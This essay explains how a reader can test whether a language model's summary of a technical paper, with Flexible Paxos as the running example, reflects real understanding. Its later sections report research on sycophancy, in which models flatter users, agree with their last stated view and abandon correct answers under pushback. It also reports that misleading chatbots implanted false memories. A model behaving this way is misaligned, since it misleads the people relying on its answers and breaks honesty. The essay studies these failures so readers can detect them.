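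About half of the participants had to guess which version they were reading. They got 35 of 98 right, and random guessing would have got about 33. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written by itself, they identified only three and attributed 20 entirely to people. One participant attributed a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Akpinar and colleagues didn't report checking that abstract against the paper, so it may have been accurate. But the participant had seen only the title and abstract, and so judged the writer's understanding mostly by the quality of the prose.

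The other participants knew how each abstract had been written. On a scale from −2 to 2, they gave the machine-written abstracts an average trust score of 0.54, compared with 0.78 for the researchers' own and 0.83 for the edited ones. People who had to guess gave the machine-written abstracts 0.51, so knowing that a model wrote them seems to have made little difference to people's trust. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

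People who trust a model's summary may go on to trust the model with other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of this kind of reasoning. Participants saw whether an answer to one question was right or wrong, then judged how likely the same source was to answer another question correctly. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. People generalised consistently enough for a program to predict their judgements, but the models' abilities often didn't follow the same pattern.

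Researchers have found that a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it when mistakes have serious consequences. A weak model makes obvious errors, so people soon learn not to use it for anything important. A stronger model answers difficult questions well, so people also rely on it for questions that seem easier, including some that it gets wrong.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs ten. It then pays to rely on the model only if it is right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91 per cent. After a good summary, a reader might put its chance of answering a question about the argument at 95 per cent. If the true figure is 80 per cent, roughly what GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 managed on the answerable questions in Dai and colleagues' test, each answer the reader relies on costs an average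 of

(0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.2 points.

A reader might never have relied on a weaker model's answers, and so would have lost nothing. The loss in this example comes from the difference between 95 and 80 per cent. A reader who knew the true figure would check the answers or not use them.

Longer explanations can also make people overconfident in a model's answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answers to test questions were correct. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's own confidence in its answer,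 people's estimates were closer to its actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The models in that experiment are now old, but the bias was in the readers, who have probably changed less than the models have. Two more sentences about latency and fault tolerance would add nothing to the sample summary's argument, but a reader might well find the longer summary more convincing.

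### Whether summaries help readers understand

Etkin and colleagues found in 2025 that people who already read well understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, according to a survey of research, *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025). Etkin and colleagues' explanation is that summaries often omit details that good comprehension depends on. This only partly fits the example of the engineer. She can restore the overlap rule because she knows the field, but reading skill cannot restore a detail that is particular to one paper.

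Other experiments have found benefits. In *From Complexity to Clarity*, David Markowitz (2024) compared GPT-4's short summaries of scientific papers with the lay summaries researchers had published alongside them. Members of the public understood the research better after reading GPT-4's versions and described it in more detail in their own words. Al-Refai and colleagues also cite Çelik and colleagues (2024), who found that text simplified by ChatGPT improved students' comprehension and ability to draw inferences.

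These results don't necessarily conflict. Markowitz compared one short text with another, while Etkin and colleagues compared a summary with the full original. A good summary may help people who would get little out of the original and hold back those who could have followed it. McNamara's experiment suggests something similar, since the students who knew least gained most from a text that left them less to infer. A summary's effect probably also depends on the questions used to test comprehension. Most people can say what *Flexible Paxos* is about without knowing the overlap rule, but they need the rule to find the right leader group for seven computers.

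A Stanford review of 52 studies, described in EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning*, found favourable but inconsistent results when students used AI for explanations, practice and feedback, and worse results when they used it to do the work for them. In one of the studies, beginners who had AI write complete programs could finish their programming tasks but understood little about the solutions.

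Students can misjudge how much they have learned. *You Did Not Learn That With AI* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea in which 88 students used GPT-4o at one of three stages of learning. Among those who used it to solve problems, the heaviest users scored lower on a later test but reported that they had learned more. Students chose how much to rely on the tool, so weaker students may have used it more. Even if that explains the lower scores, the heaviest users were still wrong about how much they had learned.

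AI help may also make people less willing to work out a missing step. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people, some of whom had an AI assistant for tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes they lost the assistant, and they then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. It seems plausible that someone who has just read several summaries would also give up sooner on a difficult passage in a paper, though the experiments didn't test this.

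### False summaries and memory

Research on memory gives some reason to doubt that someone who has read a paper will notice an error in a summary of it. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) describes a study with 328 participants, who watched an animated video in which a car turns at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a summary generated with ChatGPT that named either the correct sign or the other one, and were then asked which sign they remembered from the video. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, 83.6 per cent of those who had read the accurate summary chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who had read the misleading one.

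The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a human transcriber had. The label made no significant difference, so knowing that a summary came from a model may not protect a reader.

The difference of 39 percentage points may reflect a benefit from the accurate summary as well as harm from the false one, because the accurate summary may have raised the first figure by reminding people of a sign they had half forgotten. Sim and colleagues also point out that misleading information from any source can distort memory, an effect psychologists have studied for decades.

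Their result may not carry over to technical papers. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that the videos lasted 25 seconds and that participants read the summary one sentence at a time, with a short pause after each. Most people skim summaries faster than that. The memory test concerned one visual detail, and nothing else in the scene could show which sign was correct. Someone who remembers the argument of *Flexible Paxos* can reject a summary that gives groups of two and three, because those numbers break the rule. Someone who remembers only the numbers can't make that check, so a summary could change their memory of a participant count or a measured delay much as it changed people's memory of the sign.

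An experiment with written articles found a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), had 180 people read an article about an election in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an honest or a deliberately misleading AI summary, others discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reports that each of the five groups had 36 people, and that participants were asked about ten true details and five false ones. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the control condition or the honest versions, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and the fewest correct memories.

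With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the summary. But the chatbot result is a reason for readers to write down what they think the paper's argument is before they discuss it with a model. Unlike a witness who saw a video once, a reader can usually go back to the paper. If a summary conflicts with the reader's memory, the reader should rely on the paper. Important details are worth looking up even when the two agree.

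### Marking the steps the reader added

A reader can separate their own contribution from the summary's by writing out the argument. Starting with the paper's main conclusion, the reader lists the steps that lead to it and tries to use only what is in the summary. Whenever the argument needs something else, the reader writes it in and marks it as an addition. The additions then become questions. Here is how the engineer might do this for the sample summary:

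| Step in the argument | Where it came from | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The paper sets the sizes of write groups and leader groups separately | Summary | |
| Every write group must share a computer with every leader group | Added | What must the two kinds of group have in common? |
| Any two of five computers share a member with any four | Added | Would a leader group of three also be safe? |
| The shared computer reports an earlier write, and the new leader keeps it | Added | How does a new leader avoid replacing a write that it didn't make? |
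| Two write groups don't need to share a computer | Added | Why is it safe if two write groups have no member in common? |
| Groups of two and four are therefore safe | Summary | |
| A leader that waits for fewer replies can finish a write sooner | Added | |

Only two of the seven steps come from the summary, and the engineer added the other five. The last addition doesn't need questioning, because it is general knowledge and would be true whatever the paper argued. The other four are worth questioning, because the conclusion that two and four are safe depends on them. Most readers would produce a slightly different list, and the exact divisions between steps don't matter much. The list is useful because it shows the engineer that she supplied the connection between two and four herself.

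It helps to check words such as "so", "because", "therefore" and "by" carefully, since readers are most likely to assume a reason where they appear. The engineer might feel that the summary's "so" already includes the overlap rule. To test this, she can cover her own notes and look for the words in the summary that state the rule. If she can't find any, she added that step herself.

Experts have the most trouble noticing what they add to a summary, because the missing steps seem too obvious to write down. An expert can ask someone from a neighbouring field to read the summary and explain why the conclusion follows. The expert probably filled in the steps where that person gets stuck. The expert can also imagine explaining the argument to a student who asks "why?" after every sentence, and write down each answer that isn't in the summary.

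A novice can't fill a gap with a step he doesn't know, but he can mark where the step should be. For every "so" or "because", he tries to write the reason in his own words, and if he can't, he writes "why?". He can also find gaps by changing a detail. If he asks whether a leader group of three would also work, he won't find the answer in the summary. Even without knowing the overlap rule, he can see that the summary is missing something that would decide between three and four.

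There is some evidence that this kind of exercise works. Rozenblit and Keil's participants judged their own understanding more realistically once they had to write an explanation. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Mark Hodds, Lara Alcock and Matthew Inglis taught mathematics students to explain to themselves how each line of a proof followed from earlier ones, which improved their understanding of new proofs. Neither experiment used summaries by language models, and nobody seems to have tested whether marking added steps improves people's judgement of a model.

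The reader should write down an answer to each question, or find one in the paper, before asking the model. Otherwise, the reader may fill the gaps in the model's answers in the same way. If an engineer asks about a leader group of three and the model answers that it would be unsafe "because the quorums might not intersect", she could easily supply the rest again. If she has already written that A and B might accept a write while a new leader consults only C, D and E, she can see how much of that explanation the model gave.

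The marks show only which steps are missing from the summary. The reader added five of the seven steps, but the model may have followed those five and left them out because the user asked for eighty words. The summary provides no evidence either way about whether the model understood them.

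## Follow-up questions that test whether the argument was followed

It is natural to ask the model about the steps that the engineer added to the sample summary. A follow-up question is useful only if the model has to work out the answer from the paper. "What is the overlap rule?" is a poor question about *Flexible Paxos* because the rule is in the abstract. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often defined a concept correctly and then misused it, so a good question requires the model to apply the rule.

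Mathematics teachers face the same problem when they want to know whether a student has understood a proof. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) proposes seven kinds of question. Three are about the meaning, logical role and justification of individual statements in the proof. The other four are about the whole proof: dividing it into parts, applying its method to another problem, illustrating it with an example and summarising its main ideas, which is the only one of the seven that a summary covers.

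People find such questions fairly hard too. A University of Edinburgh blog post, *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), reports an average score of about 75 per cent on a multiple-choice set for third-year students.

### A number the paper does not print

In the five-computer example, a write needs two computers and a change of leader needs four, while the familiar majority scheme needs three for both. Several other numbers follow from these requirements, and most of them differ between the two schemes.

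| Question | Groups of two and four | Majority scheme |
|---|---|---|
| How many crashed computers still allow a change of leader? | One | Two |
| The leader is working. How many of the four followers can crash before writes stop? | Writes survive three crashes | Writes survive two |
| The leader and one follower crash. Can the other three accept new writes? | No | Yes, once they have a new leader |

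A change of leader needs replies from four of the five computers, so it is still possible after one crash but not after two. A write needs only two computers, the leader and one follower, so it can still succeed if the other three crash. Under the majority scheme, the leader needs two followers for a write.

A model working from memory of ordinary Paxos would answer "two" to the first two questions. A model that had picked up only the idea that smaller write groups make a system more fragile might get the first right but would probably get the second wrong, because writes survive more crashes than before.

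The third question combines the other two. The leader is gone, and the three computers still running are too few to install another, so the system stops until one of the crashed computers returns. An easy mistake is to answer "yes, because a write needs only two".

The reader should search the paper for the answer before using a question like these. Howard and colleagues mention in their prototype section that a system with write groups of two can't elect a new leader after two failures, and they also give a formula for the smallest leader group. A model could therefore answer the first question by finding that sentence, and a question about seven or nine computers by putting numbers into the formula. The answer to the third question is harder to look up.

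### A changed assumption

The condition |Q1| + |Q2| > N applies when any set of computers may form a group. A reader can test whether a model knows why the condition works by asking about a system where only some sets may form a group.

Suppose the leader sends every write to A and B only. How many replies does a new leader need? One is enough if it comes from A or B. Both hold every finished write, and if either promises to refuse the old leader's requests, the old leader can't finish another write. Replies from C, D and E would be useless, even though they are a majority. A model that puts the numbers into the formula will answer "four", which is safe but more than the leader needs. Howard and colleagues briefly suggest a related scheme, in which a leader announces its write groups in advance, but they don't work out this case.

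The formula can also make a safe system look unsafe. For example, twelve computers could be arranged in three rows of four, with a write needing every computer in one column and a change of leader needing every computer in one row. The group sizes, three and four, add up to only seven, but the system is still safe because every row crosses every column. Three crashes, one in each row, would be enough to prevent a change of leader. The paper has a similar grid of twenty computers, so a model might recognise the arrangement, but it would still have to work out the number of crashes.

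### A case where the method fails

Students can sometimes answer a question about a proof by matching symbols. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest a remedy for a proof that relies on a particular choice of number: give the student a poor choice and ask why the proof wouldn't work with it. For *Flexible Paxos*, the poor choice could be a leader group of three:

> Five computers keep copies of a record. A write needs two of them, and a change of leader needs three. Either describe a sequence of events in which a finished write is lost, or explain why that can't happen.

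Here is a sound answer, written for illustration:

> A finished write can be lost. Suppose A is the leader, and A and B accept a write. A then crashes and B loses its network connection. C, D and E can still supply three replies, so one of them becomes leader. None of them has seen the write, so the new leader may put a different value in its place. If a change of leader needed four replies, at least one would have to come from A or B.

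And here is a fluent wrong one, also written for illustration:

> This configuration preserves safety. Three of five replicas are a majority, and any two majorities overlap, so at least one member of the new leader's quorum will have seen the latest committed write. The smaller write quorum reduces commit latency, but availability will probably be somewhat lower during leadership changes.

The wrong answer reads at least as well as the sound one. Three of five is a majority, and any two majorities share a member, but its conclusion doesn't follow because a write group of two isn't a majority. An expert reading quickly could miss this, because the same sentence would be correct for ordinary Paxos.

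Of the ten possible groups of three, only C, D and E would miss a write held by A and B. The design would therefore usually work, so an answer that it "generally" preserves writes would be true but would not identify the flaw.

Questions like this also suit novices, because a proposed failure is easier to check than a general explanation. Someone who couldn't have found the failure can still go through a correct answer step by step, note which of the five computers hold the write at each point, and confirm that the write is lost.

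### Which step depends on which

A model can list the steps of an argument in the right order without understanding what each step is for. *TempoBench*'s results suggest that models have this weakness, since the ones it tested were better at simulating a process than at finding the conditions a result depended on. A follow-up question can test for this by asking what would go wrong if a particular step were removed.

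The sample summary omits a step in *Flexible Paxos*. Each leader has a higher number than the one before, and computers store the leader's number with each write they accept. If the replies a new leader receives report different values, it must keep the one with the highest number. A reader could ask the model what would go wrong if the new leader could keep any of them.

A final write could then be lost even with groups of two and four:

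1. Leader 1 sends out the value X, but only C accepts it before leader 1 fails. X isn't final.
2. Leader 2 collects replies from A, B, D and E, none of which has seen X. It sends out Y, and A and B accept it. Y is final.
3. Leader 3 collects replies from B, C, D and E. B reports Y, with the number 2, and C reports X, with the number 1.

If leader 3 keeps X, it can replace a write that was already final. A good answer will say that both steps are necessary. The overlap between groups ensures that Y is among the replies, and leader 3 uses the numbers to choose Y over X.

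Another good question is whether two leaders could finish different values for the same entry, one through A and B and the other through C and D. They can't, even though the pairs don't overlap, because the later leader must first hear from A or B. The answer "because quorums always intersect" relies on the familiar rule, which, as Howard and Mortier note, requires all groups to overlap.

### Where the paper and the familiar version disagree

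The most informative questions are often those that have different answers in the paper and in the familiar version. The whole table of crashes is an example. Another example uses six computers. A majority of six is four, so the familiar scheme needs four computers for a write and four for a change of leader. If the write group is lowered to three, how many fewer crashes can the system survive?

Reducing the write group from four computers to three in a six-computer system has no drawback. The leader group can stay at four, because three plus four is still more than six. The system can still change leaders after two crashes, and a working leader can now keep writing after three crashes instead of two. In an experiment with eight computers and write groups of four, Howard and colleagues measured an average delay of 37 milliseconds, compared with 42 for ordinary Paxos. A model that had learned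 only that such papers "trade performance against fault tolerance", the phrase used in the sample summary, would probably describe a drawback that doesn't exist.

Models often give the familiar answer to an unfamiliar question. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9 per cent of the original riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. By contrast, 100 people solved 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones.

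Fascendini and colleagues also estimated how well the models had memorised each riddle by giving them the beginning and asking for the rest. Better memorisation was associated with more correct answers to the original riddle and fewer to the altered version, as one would expect if the models gave the memorised answer instead of the one the altered riddle required. By analogy, a paper that modifies a very famous method may be riskier to summarise than one that modifies an obscure one.

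The models had reasoning text switched off and had to explain their answers in a single sentence, so this was close to a worst case. Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered most of the altered riddles correctly. The result supports asking questions of this kind, but it doesn't predict how often a reasoning model with the paper in its context window will get them wrong.

### Papers without a proof

The same kinds of question work for experiments, such as the trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people. A reader might ask whether a clinic should prefer dulaglutide to another drug because of this trial. The trial provides no basis for that choice, because it compared dulaglutide with a placebo. The reader might also ask whether the trial supports prescribing the drug to help teenagers with diabetes lose weight. It doesn't, because the drug had no effect on body mass index. But drugs of this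 class are well known for weight loss in adults, so a model that relied on what is typical could answer yes.

Readers who can't think of questions may be able to borrow some from OpenReview, a site where many computer science conferences publish their peer reviews and the authors' replies. Chen and colleagues got the questions for RPC-Bench there. They sorted the questions into "what", "how" and "why", and included some about how a change to an experiment could affect its results. Public reviews may also be in a model's training data, so it is safer to change the numbers or the setting in a question before asking it.

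### How to put the questions

For each question, the reader should write down their own answer, the reason for it, and the answer that the familiar version would give. Deciding in advance what counts as a correct answer also helps. "How many computers can crash?" has only five or six plausible answers, so a model may guess the right number, and the reader may want to require the right reason as well.

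Each question should go into a new conversation with the same model, settings and attached paper, and with web search and memory switched off. In a shared conversation, one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, a model that has just read "a write needs two and a change of leader needs four because every pair must meet every group of four" has little left to work out when the next question is about groups of three.

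Earlier text can also limit what the model considers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put a sample solution into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer, and counted how many different solutions the model then produced. The researchers expected the model to favour the sample's approach even when it could solve the problem in other ways. The sample summary could have a similar effect if it stays in the conversation, since the model may defend or extend what it has already written.

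In a new conversation, the model processes the paper again, so a good answer doesn't prove that it followed the argument when it wrote the summary. A reader who cares about that can ask one question right after the summary, before any discussion, and ask the rest in new conversations.

### Questions that give away the answer

It is surprisingly easy to do the model's reasoning for it. These four questions are all about the system with groups of two and three:

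| Wording | What the wording gives away | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "A write needs two of five computers and a change of leader needs three. What could happen to a finished write when the leader changes?" | That finished writes matter | Reach a verdict and find the case |
| "Is it safe if a write needs two and a change of leader needs three?" | That the answer is yes or no | Pick one and give a reason |
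| "Isn't three too few for a change of leader?" | The verdict | Give a reason |
| "Isn't three too few, because C, D and E could miss a write held by A and B?" | The verdict and the reason | Agree |

A model could reply to the last question with "Exactly: C, D and E form a quorum that excludes both replicas holding the write, so the new leader may overwrite it." This reply is correct and well put, but every idea in it comes from the question. The engineer who wrote the question may still be impressed. Experts are especially likely to ask questions like this, because they know the problem and it seems natural to mention it.

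Models also tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when the user's message wasn't a question, and higher still when it was in the first person. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which sycophancy increased from questions to statements to expressions of conviction. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), earlier work found that a user's opinion could override a model's knowledge whether or not the user claimed to be an expert.

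*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and told the models where the hints came from. The Qwen and Gemma models shifted towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as unreliable or malicious. These models had only 2 to 4 billion weights, so larger ones may be better at ignoring such hints.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* also mentions a study that found the opposite bias. Braun rephrased classification questions so that the model had to agree or disagree, and it leaned towards "no". The answer to a yes-or-no question can therefore be biased in either direction. Open questions avoid most of this bias, as do requests for a sequence of events.

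If a proposal has to appear in the question, "an engineer proposes groups of two and three" is better than "I think two and three would work". The reader should also include some safe designs, because if every design has a flaw, a model that always objects will get full marks.

### Repeating and rephrasing the questions

A model's software usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test. They asked a model the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Two answers belonged to the same group if each implied the other. They then calculated

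H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all the groups. H is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they scatter.

Suppose a model answers the question about changing leaders ten times, and eight answers amount to "one crash" and two to "two crashes". The entropy H, using natural logarithms, is about 0.50. An even split would give 0.69.

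Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, H separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that ignored meaning and treated every wording as different scored 0.69. The models tested, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now obsolete, but the idea is easy to apply by hand. In MIT's course notes, students ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in substance.

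Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method can't detect an error that a model makes every time. If the model answers "two crashes" ten times out of ten, H is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), H scored only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites work by Tan and colleagues in which H scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that were the same every time.

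A model's memory of the familiar version of a paper's method is a likely source of this kind of error. If its memory of ordinary Paxos overrides the paper's text once, it may do so every time.

Reasoning makes a model's answers more likely to be right, but when they are wrong, repeating the question is less likely to reveal it. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, on five sets of mathematics and science questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 per cent. But the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of their answers right fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average.

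Asking another company's model has the same limitation. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also share an error. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit in which confident errors recurred across providers. MIT's notes advise students not to count a second model's agreement as a source.

Rephrasing a question can reveal errors that repeating it misses. A reader can ask how many of the five computers may crash before a change of leader can't be completed, and in another conversation ask how many must still be running for it to succeed. With groups of two and four, one may crash and four must be running. If the model's answers are one and three, they contradict each other. The reader can also describe the computers as five archives that keep copies of a register, which shouldn't change the answer.

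Even the best models of late 2026 aren't fully consistent on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86 per cent.

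Much of that drop could be simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also built the families from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, so errors are probably rarer on ordinary easy questions.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. This suggests that a model's answers about a paper's charts need more checking than its answers about the text. The exam also shows that one correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems, although it doesn't measure whether models can follow a long argument. Asking each important question three times, with at least one rephrasing, is a reasonable compromise between effort and reliability.

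### How much a set of answers proves

Suppose that a model that followed the argument answers 90 per cent of such questions correctly, and one that didn't answers 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how the evidence adds up. A correct answer is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely from a model that followed the argument. A wrong answer is 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely from one that didn't. If the answers are independent, the factors multiply:

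| Answers to five questions | Odds that the answers favour |
|---|---|
| Five right | About 58 to 1 that the model followed the argument |
| Four right, one wrong | About 4 to 1 that it did |
| Three right, two wrong | About 3 to 1 that it did not |

The reader has to combine these odds with what they believed beforehand. Someone who started by thinking the model was as likely as not to have followed the paper should be about 98 per cent confident that it did after five right answers, and about 81 per cent after four. Someone who started at 20 per cent should be at about 94 per cent after five and 52 per cent after four.

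An answer that seems wrong is worth checking, because one wrong answer makes a big difference. The reader's answer may be mistaken, or the question may have been ambiguous. For example, "How many computers can crash?" has one answer for a change of leader and another for writes, so a model that answers for the case the reader didn't mean may still have understood the paper.

The choice of questions matters more than their number. Suppose a model that followed a paper's argument would answer each question correctly 90 per cent of the time. If a model that hadn't followed it would still be right 80 per cent of the time, because the answers are in the abstract or are common knowledge, five right answers favour the conclusion that the model followed the argument by less than 2 to 1. Questions are more informative when the paper's answer differs from that of a more familiar version of the argument.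 If a model that hadn't followed the paper would get such a question right only 10 per cent of the time, a single right answer favours the conclusion that it did follow the paper by 9 to 1.

A reader can roughly estimate the lower figure by asking the same model the same questions with only the abstract attached. If it does just as well, the questions don't test whether it followed the rest of the paper. A strong model might well do as well with only the abstract of *Flexible Paxos*, because the abstract contains the overlap rule and the model can work out the consequences. Its answers would still be evidence that it can apply the rule, but not that it followed the proof.

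The odds of 58 to 1 also assume that the five answers are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose a model that didn't follow the argument has a 20 per cent chance of having picked up the formula for group sizes, and that it answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly with the formula and 27.5 per cent without it. Its average is still 40 per cent, but it now gets all five right about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if the answers were independent. The odds therefore fall to about 5 to 1.

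Five questions about group sizes for five, seven, nine, eleven and thirteen computers are an extreme case, because one formula answers them all. Asking the same question five times shows whether the answer is stable, but the repeats should count as one answer in the calculation. It is better to ask one question about crashes, one about the fixed pair A and B, one about leaders' numbers, one about the faulty design and one about six computers. No single formula answers all five, but they all involve the overlap rule, so the true odds will still be lower than 58 to 1.

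## Reading the model's answers and its written reasoning

A reply to a follow-up question is easy to score if it gives a number and a reason. But a model may reply with a fluent paragraph that contains no answer, or change its answer as soon as the reader objects. Many models also show written reasoning, which looks like an account of how they reached the answer but may not be one.

### Signs of trouble in conversation

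Suppose a reader asks whether the system with write groups of two and leader groups of four can still accept writes after the leader and one follower crash. It can't, because installing a new leader takes four computers and only three remain. A model that hasn't worked this out may reply that the paper treats replication and leader election separately, so designers can choose smaller write quorums. That reply only rewords the summary. The reader can check for this by crossing out everything in the answer that was already in the summary and seeing whether anything is left.

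The model may also reply with a general lesson, such as that fault-tolerant systems have to balance availability against consistency. The reader can test such a reply by changing a number in the question. With groups of three and three, the answer would be yes, but the remark about balance would fit just as well, so it doesn't answer either question. The reader can fairly ask again for a yes or no with a reason.

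A later reply can also contradict an earlier one. The model might say that leaders can still change after one crash, then say two after the reader corrects it about writes. Each reply reads well by itself, so it helps to keep a list of the numbers the model has given. A model can reasonably correct itself, but it should also change whatever depended on the old answer. If it raises the leader group from three to four, the number of crashes that still allow a change of leader should fall from two to one. If that number stays at two, the model has probably changed one figure without following the argument.

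The model may agree with whatever the user said last. For example, it may agree that three replies are enough for a change of leader and, two messages later, that four are necessary. Experts can easily miss this because nearly everything they say about the paper is true, so a model that always agrees with them is nearly always right.

Apologies are a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models. The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85 per cent of replies, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. Of the replies with an explicit apology, 59 per cent kept the claim. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, compared with 40 per cent for a small DeepSeek model. The categories don't record whether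 the original claim was true, so a model that rarely abandons its claims could be keeping correct answers or repeating wrong ones.

### How often answers change under challenge

*Are You Sure?* (2023), by Philippe Laban and colleagues, was an early measurement of how often models change an answer when challenged with a question such as "Are you sure?". According to Alnasser and colleagues' summary, the models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Accuracy probably fell anyway because the models started with more right answers than wrong ones, and because a wrong answer can change into another wrong one.

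Recent models can still give way if the user persists. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who was mistaken about a fact and made a new argument in every message. They counted a collapse when the model being tested asserted the user's false claim as a general truth. These are the shares of 100 questions on which each model had collapsed:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
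|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

For each model, the figures include between two and eight questions on which the first reply already lacked the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, which may have raised its score. Few readers will argue with a model 25 times, so the figures for five turns are more relevant here, though even five turns would take an unusually determined user.

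The wording of an objection can matter as much as the choice of model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models on short moral dilemmas, with and without an objection from the user. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without an objection when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user just expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the doubt. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of objection barely predicted susceptibility to the other, so a single sycophancy score is of little use to someone choosing a model.

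Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that small open models followed the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the user's objection named an answer than when it didn't. Models can also accept a false premise in the original request. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to prove competition theorems altered to be false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time.

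### Challenging right and wrong answers alike

A model that changes its answer after an objection may have found a mistake, or it may only have given in. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, separated these cases by responding to both right and wrong answers with the same objection: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models then wrote a reply of limited length and answered the multiple-choice question again.

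| Model and maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

With more room to reason, both models corrected far more of their mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, the objection changes accuracy by

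(1 − a)c − ak.

The objection therefore helps only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that limit is about 76 per cent, and the model started at 66 per cent.

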